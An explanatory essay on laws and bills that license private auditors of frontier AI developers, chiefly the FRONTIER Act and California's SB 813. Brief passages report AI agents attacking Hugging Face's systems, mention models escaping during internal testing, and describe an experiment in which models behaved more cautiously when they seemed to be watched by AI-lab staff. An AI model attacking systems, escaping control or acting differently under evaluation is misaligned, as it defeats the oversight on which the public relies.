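# Licensing private auditors of AI developers and defining adequate safety

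## What a licensed auditor is and where the idea came from

A licensed auditor is a private organisation that a government permits to assess artificial intelligence (AI) developers. The government decides the purpose of the audits, grants licences and can revoke them. The auditor carries out the audits, usually for a fee, and the developer gives the auditor access to its records, staff and systems. The public would bear much of the harm if an auditor missed a dangerous system, but it is not a party to the contracts and relies on the government to protect its interests. American bills call the auditor an "independent verification organization", or IVO. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

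The auditor's work starts from the developer's safety framework. The Act calls this a "frontier AI framework", which it defines as a company's written rules for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute in one of certain listed ways, such as helping with a biological weapon.

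Frameworks set thresholds and tie safeguards to them. For example, a framework might say that a model crosses a threshold once it can give a person with no training in biology real help towards a biological weapon, beyond what that person could find in public sources. The developer would then commit not to release such a model until a filter blocks these requests and outside experts have tried and failed to get round it. Someone has to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. Someone also has to decide whether the threshold and the filter are good enough, which is much harder.

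### Testing, auditing, assessing, certifying

People use the word "audit" for several activities that have little in common. One is testing a model, which measures what it can do but doesn't evaluate the company that developed it. For example, biologists might spend a week trying to extract weapon instructions from the model and recording how far they get.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, for example whether it ran the tests it promised and switched the filter on before release. Under the Act, a large developer must hire a third party to do this every year. The third party must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but it doesn't need a licence. The weakness of a compliance audit is that a developer could set its threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, follow the framework exactly, and pass.

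An auditor who assesses adequacy checks whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the filter works, regardless of what the framework says. The Act allows only licensed IVOs to make this assessment and requires it only for the very largest developers.

Certification is a formal statement that a developer or product has met a standard, which courts, customers or insurers can rely on. An assessment doesn't have to end in certification. Under the Act, the IVO produces a report that lists deficiencies and recommends corrective actions, whereas in other designs the purpose of the assessment is to decide whether to issue a certificate.

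The nonprofit Fathom, which campaigns for the IVO model, insists that an adequacy assessment include a lot of testing. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from June 2026, compares the auditor's work to an independent crash test and contrasts it with an audit of paperwork. Fathom was describing an earlier draft of the federal bill, and the July text is less definite. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department has not yet written the minimum requirements, so an IVO might run its own tests on every model or mostly read the results of other people's tests.

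### Licence, registration, accreditation, approval

A government can also recognise auditors in several ways, of which licensing is the strictest. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield describe licensing as a duty to obtain and keep authorisation before offering a service, with penalties for anyone who works without it. Registration can be much weaker, sometimes requiring an organisation only to file information and join a list. When Congress created a registration scheme for credit rating agencies in 2006, it barred the securities regulator from regulating the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them. Accreditation is a judgment, often made by a specialist body, that an organisation is competent at a kind of work. Competitors without it may still be allowed to operate. Approval usually means that a government accepts a particular organisation for a particular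 purpose. In England and Wales, for example, a public board set up under a 2007 Act approves the regulators that license lawyers.

People who draft AI bills use "licensed" and "accredited" interchangeably. A Virginia General Assembly bill refers to independent verification organizations (IVOs) "licensed" by a state agency, and an Ohio House bill would create an IVO "license", while Fathom also calls the same bodies "accredited evaluators". It is safer to ignore the label and look at what the government must find before it approves an auditor, and what the auditor can no longer do once the government revokes that approval.

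### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, first presented their proposal in 2019. Their argument began with the gap between public and private resources. The US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion on all the sciences in 2017, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development that year. They argued that public agencies with fixed budgets and few engineers could not design rules as fast as companies designed AI.

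*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls this the technical deficit of legislatures and regulators. It also describes a democratic deficit, which arises when industry writes its own rules. Some technical standards raise no political question. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, published safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, no one disputed that boilers should be kept from exploding. Standards for AI do raise political questions. In 2021 the International Organization for Standardization, a private network of national standards bodies, published a document on bias in AI systems that offers statistical measures for something courts decide in other settings by weighing evidence and argument. Most of the experts on such committees work for companies that will adopt the standard, and the public must pay to read the result. Hadfield and Clark similarly complained that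 the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, required companies to manage risk but made no policy choice about how much risk was acceptable.

Under their proposal, elected governments set the required outcomes and are accountable for them. An outcome can be a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators use private money to develop the methods, and get a licence only if they can show that their methods achieve the outcomes. Companies must buy the services of one licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators then compete on cost and efficiency. They should have no room to compete on safety, because each must meet the government's outcomes to keep its licence.

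The 2023 paper also shows how the market could cross borders without a treaty. In its example, there are seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one convenes jury-like panels. Country A licenses all seven. Country B distrusts the panels and licenses the other six. Country C distrusts checks on training data and licenses the other four. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, though each country may set its own targets.

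Clark and Hadfield worked out one case in detail, commercial drones that rely on machine learning. Such models have a known flaw in that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. An attacker could fool a drone in much the same way.

The legislature first passes a statute naming an oversight agency, which might be national, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or local, like the city offices that regulate ride-sharing. The agency sets the required outcome, such as how often attacks on drones in service may succeed. Firms then apply for licences as private regulators, supporting their applications with measurements, case studies and performance audits. San Francisco could honour a licence from Los Angeles. Every company that makes or flies these drones must then sign up with a licensed regulator and hand over data. The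 regulator might keep a secret bank of attacks and run each model against it before the drone flies, or require the company to train its models on hostile inputs. The agency audits the regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licences. It also keeps the market open, for instance by capping a regulator's market share or by making it pass on test results when a client leaves for a competitor. A regulator that does well can apply to extend its licence to other models or hazards.

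The drone example is simple because a tester can run thousands of attacks and count how many succeed. Catastrophes are rare, and a government cannot wait for a few of them to learn which auditors are good. It has to judge the auditors' methods in advance, which takes the kind of technical judgment that the design was meant to spare it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports on an April 2024 workshop of 33 experts, who concluded that governments still needed clear goals for safe AI and stronger technical expertise before such a market could run.

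Clark and Hadfield themselves raise a second worry, that there may be too little competition between regulators. If only two or three companies build a type of AI, they write, a market of several regulators will be hard to sustain. The number of companies building the most advanced AI is not much larger than that. Their closest working precedent, the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, is not very encouraging either. There were nine approved regulators when they wrote, but each oversees its own professional title, and a solicitor cannot become a barrister just to get a better regulator. Few lawyers switched regulators, and the regulators changed their methods little.

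The private regulators in these papers also have more power than the auditors in today's bills. They write requirements and, with the government's authority, collect fines, while an IVO under the FRONTIER Act assesses, reports and recommends.

### From compulsion to an opt-in, and partly back

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) kept the licensed private bodies but no longer required developers to use them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, was mainly worried about tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages. It already governs AI by default in the United States, and Ball thinks it does so badly when the harm comes from a user's misuse. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone sells water from a spring that confers human intelligence, and asks whether the seller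 should be liable for everything that anyone ever does with that intelligence. He also has a practical objection, which is that judges and juries without expertise would set the first real safety standards in whatever case happened to arrive first.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because an AI developer can monitor requests and refuse some of them, while a phone company can hardly screen calls for fraud. Ball's own list of desirable safeguards includes usage monitoring and resistance to users who try to break a model's restrictions. But the point about uncertainty doesn't depend on the analogy, and it explains what Ball offers developers in exchange for oversight.

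Under the proposal, a legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical credibility and independence from industry. A developer may opt in to one of these bodies, which publishes standards, audits the developer once a year and certifies it. Certification gives the developer a legal safe harbour from tort suits over harm that users cause by misusing its model. The safe harbour does not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as an escape during internal testing. The private body can withdraw the protection for non-compliance. If the commission revokes the body's licence, every developer under that body loses protection at once, which should discourage developers from rushing to the most lenient auditor. Ball would also accept weaker versions, such as protection only for incidents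 that cause less than $500 million in damage.

Ball's proposal gives the government a smaller role than Hadfield and Clark's does. The commission checks whether an applicant is technically able to do the certifying it proposes, and has no broad power to make rules. Lawmakers could add specific targets later, once there are data on real harms. Until then, the private bodies both write the standard and check developers against it. This may well fix the technical deficit, but it leaves much of the democratic deficit in place.

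Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the paper appeared, and Fathom turned the idea into model legislation, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* restores the missing step, in which the government sets outcomes with feedback from the public. Licensed IVOs then write technical criteria and verify the models of companies that volunteer. A company that passes earns a seal of approval, and a state may add a legal benefit. Instead of Ball's full shield, Fathom describes a milder rebuttable presumption, under which a court presumes that the company complied unless the other side proves otherwise. A model loses its certificate if it stops meeting the criteria, and IVOs that are no longer independent of industry lose their licences.

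By June 2026 Fathom no longer wanted participation to be voluntary for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system, because it thought the stakes were too high to leave the choice to developers. It still preferred an opt-in system for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom also granted that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one. Its proposal for the gravest risks is therefore compulsory, like Hadfield and Clark's original idea, but places less confidence in the market.

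### The case for a public auditor

A government could also use its own staff instead of private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, from cybersecurity in nuclear plants to company accounts, and finds that public bodies do more of the work themselves when an audit is "critical". Four things make an audit critical: the risk is poorly understood, it could badly hurt outsiders, a company's claims are costly to verify, and the auditor sees sensitive information. A concentrated industry also favors public auditing, because a few companies need only a few audits. When an audit is less critical, efficiency matters more, and the job can go to whoever has the staff, skills and access or can build them most cheaply.

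Applying this reasoning to AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies participate directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings and concern critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most governance and security reviews, along with simple benchmark tests that don't require such access.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. As Stein and colleagues acknowledge, the nine cases show who audits but provide little evidence about whether the audits work. Their scores also leave it unclear where AI belongs. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages the four criteria with measures such as market concentration, nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, aviation 2.43, and radio devices and accounting 1.43 each. Advanced AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86. At the low end, private auditors would be enough for most purposes,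 while at the high end, AI would score above nuclear cybersecurity.

A public auditor also guarantees little without enough staff. Stein and colleagues treat aviation as a field with heavy public involvement. Clark and Hadfield treat it as a warning, because before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 the FAA had delegated much of its oversight to staff managed by Boeing. Government inspectors found that one FAA official, responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who did the agency's work, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body for AI in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of full-time auditing staff if the risks prove high. They based that figure on an industry worth $25 billion, the estimated size of the American AI industry in 2024.

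The FRONTIER Act has private auditors, retained by the developers, judge whether a developer's protection against catastrophe is adequate, with access to unredacted records and systems. That is an odd choice by Stein and colleagues' criteria, since few audits could be more critical. Stein and colleagues would trust auditors of this kind only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard, and neither is yet true for the most advanced AI.

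## Which laws and bills use private auditors, and what an audit does for the developer

Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year but does not license the auditors. In California, auditors must register with the state, but developers don't have to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would require audits and license the auditors of the very largest companies.

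The table compares these and other schemes by whether the developer must have an audit, whether the auditor needs the government's permission, and what legal benefit the developer gets from a good result.

| Scheme | Status, December 2026 | Is an audit compulsory? | Must the auditor have a licence? | Legal effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No | Auditors must register; IVO status is an optional extra | A court may weigh the audit as evidence |
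| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 2026 | Yes, every year, for large developers | No | Fulfils a legal duty |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | No | A state commission is studying a licence | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Bill in the US House | Yes, every year | No | Fulfils a legal duty |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Bill in the US House | Yes, with a report at least every six months | Yes | Fulfils a legal duty |
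| California ASSURE Act | Introduced December 2026 | Yes, for large developers | The state assigns the evaluators | None announced |
| EU code of practice | Published 2025 | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | No | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |

### SB 813: from immunity to evidence

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote California's SB 813, and Fathom sponsored it. The bill originally offered AI developers legal protection in exchange for oversight. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence to a lawsuit unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

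SB 813's legal safe harbour was wider than Ball's, which covered only misuse by users and excluded reckless developers. SB 813 also protected reckless developers, any company that deployed the product and anyone who used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

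The committee's main objection was that immunity would discourage a company from looking for dangers, because anything it learned might later help to prove intent. The risk of losing a lawsuit, by contrast, gives a company a reason to keep looking after it has passed an inspection. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. A coalition of technology and children's groups objected that the defence depended on whether the product had a certificate when the injury happened, so a developer would keep its protection even while the attorney general was taking steps against its certifier. Under Ball's proposal, revoking the certifier's licence would have ended the protection at once.

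Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that the liability shield was unnecessary if certifiers did their job, because a company can already tell a court that it followed a good safety standard, and the court can decide that this was careful enough. The group also argued that the shield would be harmful if the standard was poor, because it would still defeat the injured person's claim. Businesses that stood to gain immunity also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could say what "heightened care" or "acceptable mitigation of risk" meant, and TechNet, a trade association, wanted the state to rely on existing standards bodies.

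In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only, which admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome. The committee passed the bill 10–0. The change substantially weakened developers' protection. Plaintiffs in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would matter mainly when they had very little evidence. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) still warned that it might make trials more complex, at about $10,500 in staff costs for each day in court.

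By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's provisions without it and does not explain the removal. Consumer Attorneys and the technology and children's groups still opposed the bill in January, but by July only business groups did. Removing the presumption probably helped end the consumer side's opposition. It also gave industry a new complaint. TechNet now objected, correctly, that the scheme lacked "clear incentives".

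The bill changed again over the summer. The June version would have set up a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for developers that wanted to go well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final text drops the commission and the tiers and leaves the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

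The legal protection has shrunk to one sentence, which committee amendments added to the bill in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, says that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

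Suppose a certified medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose after its developer ignored an engineer's warning about dosage errors. Under the March 2025 text, the patient loses because ignoring a warning is not the same as intending harm. Under the version with a presumption, the warning is evidence of carelessness that rebuts the presumption, and an ordinary trial follows. The enacted law has no presumption, and the jury hears about both the audit and the warning, which is close to what Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do.

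The wording also favours neither side, because it makes the fact of an audit relevant whether or not the model did well. A developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took care, and a plaintiff may well offer the same audit if the auditor had pointed out the fault.

### Auditors first, audits later

SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to engage an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1. But the agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for approving IVOs. An IVO files its first annual report no sooner than a year after its approval, so the first reports might not arrive until 2029.

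AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is stricter with auditors. It creates a state registry and forbids any unregistered person or company to offer or conduct an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave evidence on the California bills. Auditors must therefore register, but they can work without IVO status, which is a further title for those with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk.

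The legislature reached this arrangement after several attempts to require audits had failed. SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, included a yearly compliance audit until legislators removed it before passing the bill. Bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots lost their audit clauses in much the same way. In July 2026 the Assembly committee found no enacted requirement for an independent AI audit in California, and it attributed this to the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry associations had already called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405.

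So California is establishing the auditing profession first and may require audits later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as the first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

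### Illinois and the states still deciding

Illinois's SB 315 covers developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. It mostly follows California's SB 53, but adds a yearly compliance audit by a third party with access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings, and the state attorney general and the emergency management agency can see the report. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which will be hard because the field has few of them.

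Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend a bill, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027. Connecticut has a pilot program under SB 5, and Ohio legislators have proposed IVOs in HB 628. A New York State Senate bill deals with outside verifiers who would check whether a large developer complies with its own safety framework.

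TechNet cited the Ohio and Connecticut schemes in arguing against SB 813. It wrote that each state would develop its own idea of best practice, and that a company operating in all of them might face technically incompatible demands. No such conflict has appeared yet, partly because only one of these schemes imposes any obligations. But the worry explains why industry cares so much about federal preemption, the power of Congress to override state law.

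The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. No one licenses the evaluators. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

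### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). One section of the draft covered IVOs. Other provisions covered cybersecurity, education, fraud and the energy use of data centres, and many of them came from older bipartisan bills (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July the sponsors took out the material on frontier developers and introduced it as a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

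The draft would have required every large frontier developer to retain a licensed IVO, which would check both compliance and adequacy. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The July bill requires only the very largest developers to retain a licensed IVO. It also moves the licensing power from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

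The text before the U.S. House of Representatives has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit |
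| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment of adequacy |

A company enters the lowest tier when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. To enter a higher tier, it must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, which include its affiliates' revenue and spending.

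The revenue test leaves a gap. An independent lab could raise $12 billion from investors and spend it all on a model that it uses only for its own research. With no revenue, it would stay in the lowest tier and never need an audit of any kind. Yet the Act treats internal use of models as a source of catastrophic risk and requires IVOs to assess it. A company's spending would be a better measure of that risk than its revenue.

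The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them but not lower them. Progress in algorithms and hardware is one of the factors to consider. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the thresholds. Lowering them to cover it would require a new law.

The duty to retain an IVO starts one year after the government first licenses an organisation with the capacity to do the work, or 90 days after a company enters the top tier, whichever is later. This avoids the problem in Illinois, where the duty to hire auditors began before an auditing profession existed. It also means that if no applicant earns a licence, no developer has to undergo an adequacy assessment. The Act requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report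 every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

A developer that passes an audit gets no protection from lawsuits under the Act, which grants immunity only to the IVO. A developer that fails to retain an IVO or refuses it access faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. This makes the Act much harsher than the proposals it descends from, in which legal protection was a developer's only reason to take part.

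### Preemption and the politics of the bill

Developers as a group would gain relief from state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence suits should be unaffected. They would also keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how businesses use AI and what the state itself buys.

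The word "new" in the summary is puzzling, because states had already enacted, or were about to enact, the three statutes it names as targets (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315). The sponsors evidently mean to displace existing duties as well as future ones. California's auditor laws look less likely to be displaced, at least on the summary's wording, because SB 813 imposes no duties on developers and the registration duty in AB 1405 falls on auditors.

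Illinois would keep much of what SB 315 requires, because the federal compliance audit follows it almost item by item, down to the list of personnel and the lead auditor's signature. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties, although a suit by the US attorney general would take priority. But states would lose the power to require more, which matters if the federal rules turn out to be weak or the Commerce Department is slow to enforce them. The preemption in the Great American AI Act draft was broader but temporary. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

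Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. One of them, Representative Scott Franklin, praised it in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. Fathom also welcomed the bill, calling it the first federal blueprint for independent verification. In 2025, Fathom told California legislators that it was one of only a handful of organisations that could qualify as certifiers under SB 813. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations.

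Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the Act the most promising proposal so far. He argues that detailed technical standards would soon be out of date if they were written into the statute, and that the Act avoids this by leaving the judgment to licensed organisations. Hadfield and Clark made the same argument for regulatory markets. LawAI's objection that developers should not choose their own auditors also applies to the Act, since each developer would pick its IVO.

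Support for going beyond transparency also comes from outside this circle. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued, eight months before the Act appeared, that publishing safety frameworks was not enough. By then, several companies had reported higher risks of their models helping with biological threats, and several had found people using their models in cyberattacks. This argument supports some further duty, but it supports a public auditor as much as a licensed private one.

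In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the Act after July 23, the day the sponsors introduced it and the House referred it to two committees. If the Act has not passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's next bill

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or ASSURE Act, as AB 1 of the new session. The bill would reverse California's voluntary approach, which Newsom had signed into law three months earlier. Large developers would have to accept state-assigned evaluators working inside the company, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

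Her office says the ASSURE Act responds to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SB 53 already required developers to report critical safety incidents, but it was unclear whether this one met the legal threshold, and much of what the public learned came from companies' voluntary disclosures. The Act would widen the definition of a critical safety incident and shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour when lives are at imminent risk. It would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and allow the state's Office of Emergency Services to issue emergency orders.

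The California bill would cover smaller developers than the federal FRONTIER Act. It would classify a developer as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Over three years, that is about $300 million, less than a third of the spending required for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also reports that the bill would bring more companies under the state's rules.

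The two bills would be hard to reconcile, because the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose auditing obligations such as a duty to accept embedded evaluators. The summary does not list emergency orders among the prohibited measures. California may well act first. Its session starts in earnest on January 4, 2027, and Congress appears unable to agree on AI rules, according to White (2026) in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

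### Which developers would volunteer?

A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join. The first version of SB 813 offered immunity, but the legislature removed it, leaving mostly the benefit to a developer's reputation. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought this might be enough, because customers and government purchasers would trust a product that had passed an independent check. That is plausible for ordinary products, and SB 813 is open to AI systems of every kind. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy diagnostic software until the seller produces an audit.

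Reputation gives developers less reason to seek an audit when the risk is catastrophic. A firm that buys a coding assistant cares whether it writes good code, but bears almost none of the harm if the same model helps a stranger build a weapon, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model audited for that danger. An audit can also hurt a developer that expects to do badly, because it creates a record that a plaintiff might use. Careful developers will therefore tend to volunteer, while the careless ones, which the public most needs someone to check, will tend to stay out.

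OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code in 2025. Meta refused, even though signing made it easier to show compliance with a law that applied to all four. Meta's refusal shows that a voluntary scheme can miss one of the largest companies in the field, though it doesn't show that Meta's models were less safe. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported compulsory audits in Illinois. The companies most willing to volunteer may be the ones that would have to change least under a mandate.

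Stronger legal protection would attract more developers, but it would most help those with the most to fear from lawsuits, who would have good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Because the May 2025 presumption gave developers so little protection, it carried less of this risk but would probably have attracted few of them.

Making audits mandatory ensures that developers take part, but the audits can mean little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A developer under a legal duty will buy whatever audit the law accepts, and the public may find it more reassuring than it should. Anthropic was cautious for a similar reason in 2024, when it expected the law to require third-party testing eventually but thought it was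 not yet obvious what the requirement should be. By June 2026 it wanted the law to require independent evaluation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that failed.

For catastrophic risk, the case for mandatory audits is stronger than the case for voluntary ones. Poor methods would weaken both equally, but a voluntary scheme would also miss developers that declined to take part. A delayed start, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, gives auditors time to organise. California's voluntary system has a fair chance of being useful below the frontier, where customers bear more of the harm and can demand an audit themselves.

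## What an organisation must show to get a licence

An organisation that wants to become an IVO under the FRONTIER Act must give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a detailed plan for assessing AI developers. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is good enough. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives leaves the application procedure to regulations, but it lists what the plan must contain and sets a very high standard for approving it.

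### The applicant's plan

The plan must first list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies the applicant would use to judge the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it detects. For biological weapons, an applicant might propose an experiment in which some novices plan a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help and others plan it with a search engine. The experiment would measure what the model adds to a novice's abilities, but not whether managers would act on a bad result. To judge that, the applicant might propose interviewing the staff who can stop a release and examining what they did on past occasions.

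The applicant must also explain how it would specify the fixes a developer must make and check that they have been made. If testers got round a filter, for example, the plan might call for a different team to attack the repaired version. Otherwise the developer could block the original attacks but not similar ones.

The plan must describe how the applicant will keep its methods up to date as models and companies change. This matters because the licence does not expire. The June draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) relicense IVOs periodically. The July bill does not require renewal, so once the Under Secretary has approved a plan, no one has to review it again until something goes wrong. The bill also has no procedure for approving changes to a plan. An IVO that switched to a better test would probably keep its licence,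 because a departure from the plan is grounds for revocation only if it materially impairs the IVO's work. But after two years of such changes, the IVO's methods might differ greatly from those the Under Secretary examined.

Lastly, the applicant must name any subcontractors it proposes to use and describe the technical qualifications of everyone who would conduct assessments. Few organisations could do without subcontractors, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk ranges from nuclear weapons to models that escape their developer's control. An applicant that is strong in cybersecurity could hire a biosecurity laboratory to assess biological risks. The subcontractor has the same duties as the IVO for its part of the work, including those on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but the IVO remains responsible for the whole report.

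The Act sets no minimum qualification for an IVO's staff, such as a degree, an examination or a number of years in the field. The Under Secretary judges the staff as one element of the plan. The Act is more specific about the unlicensed firms that carry out compliance audits, which must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.

### Is every element adequate?

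To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must make two findings. One is that the applicant is independent from the industry, which depends on its funding and people. The other is that "every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. The list of findings ends in an "and" with nothing after it, perhaps left over from a longer list. The Under Secretary may add further findings by regulation.

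The more sensible reading of the finding is that the plan must be good enough to detect when a model falls short and to identify what would put it right. No applicant could pass on a literal reading, because an IVO only examines a developer and recommends changes, and can't ensure safety if the developer ignores them. The drafters seem to have recognised this in the rules on revocation, which let an IVO keep its licence after a model falls short if the IVO found the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and was ignored.

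Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed in September 2026 for what a rigorous AI audit involves. A month earlier, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce had published an experiment that helps explain why such a standard is hard to write. Its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

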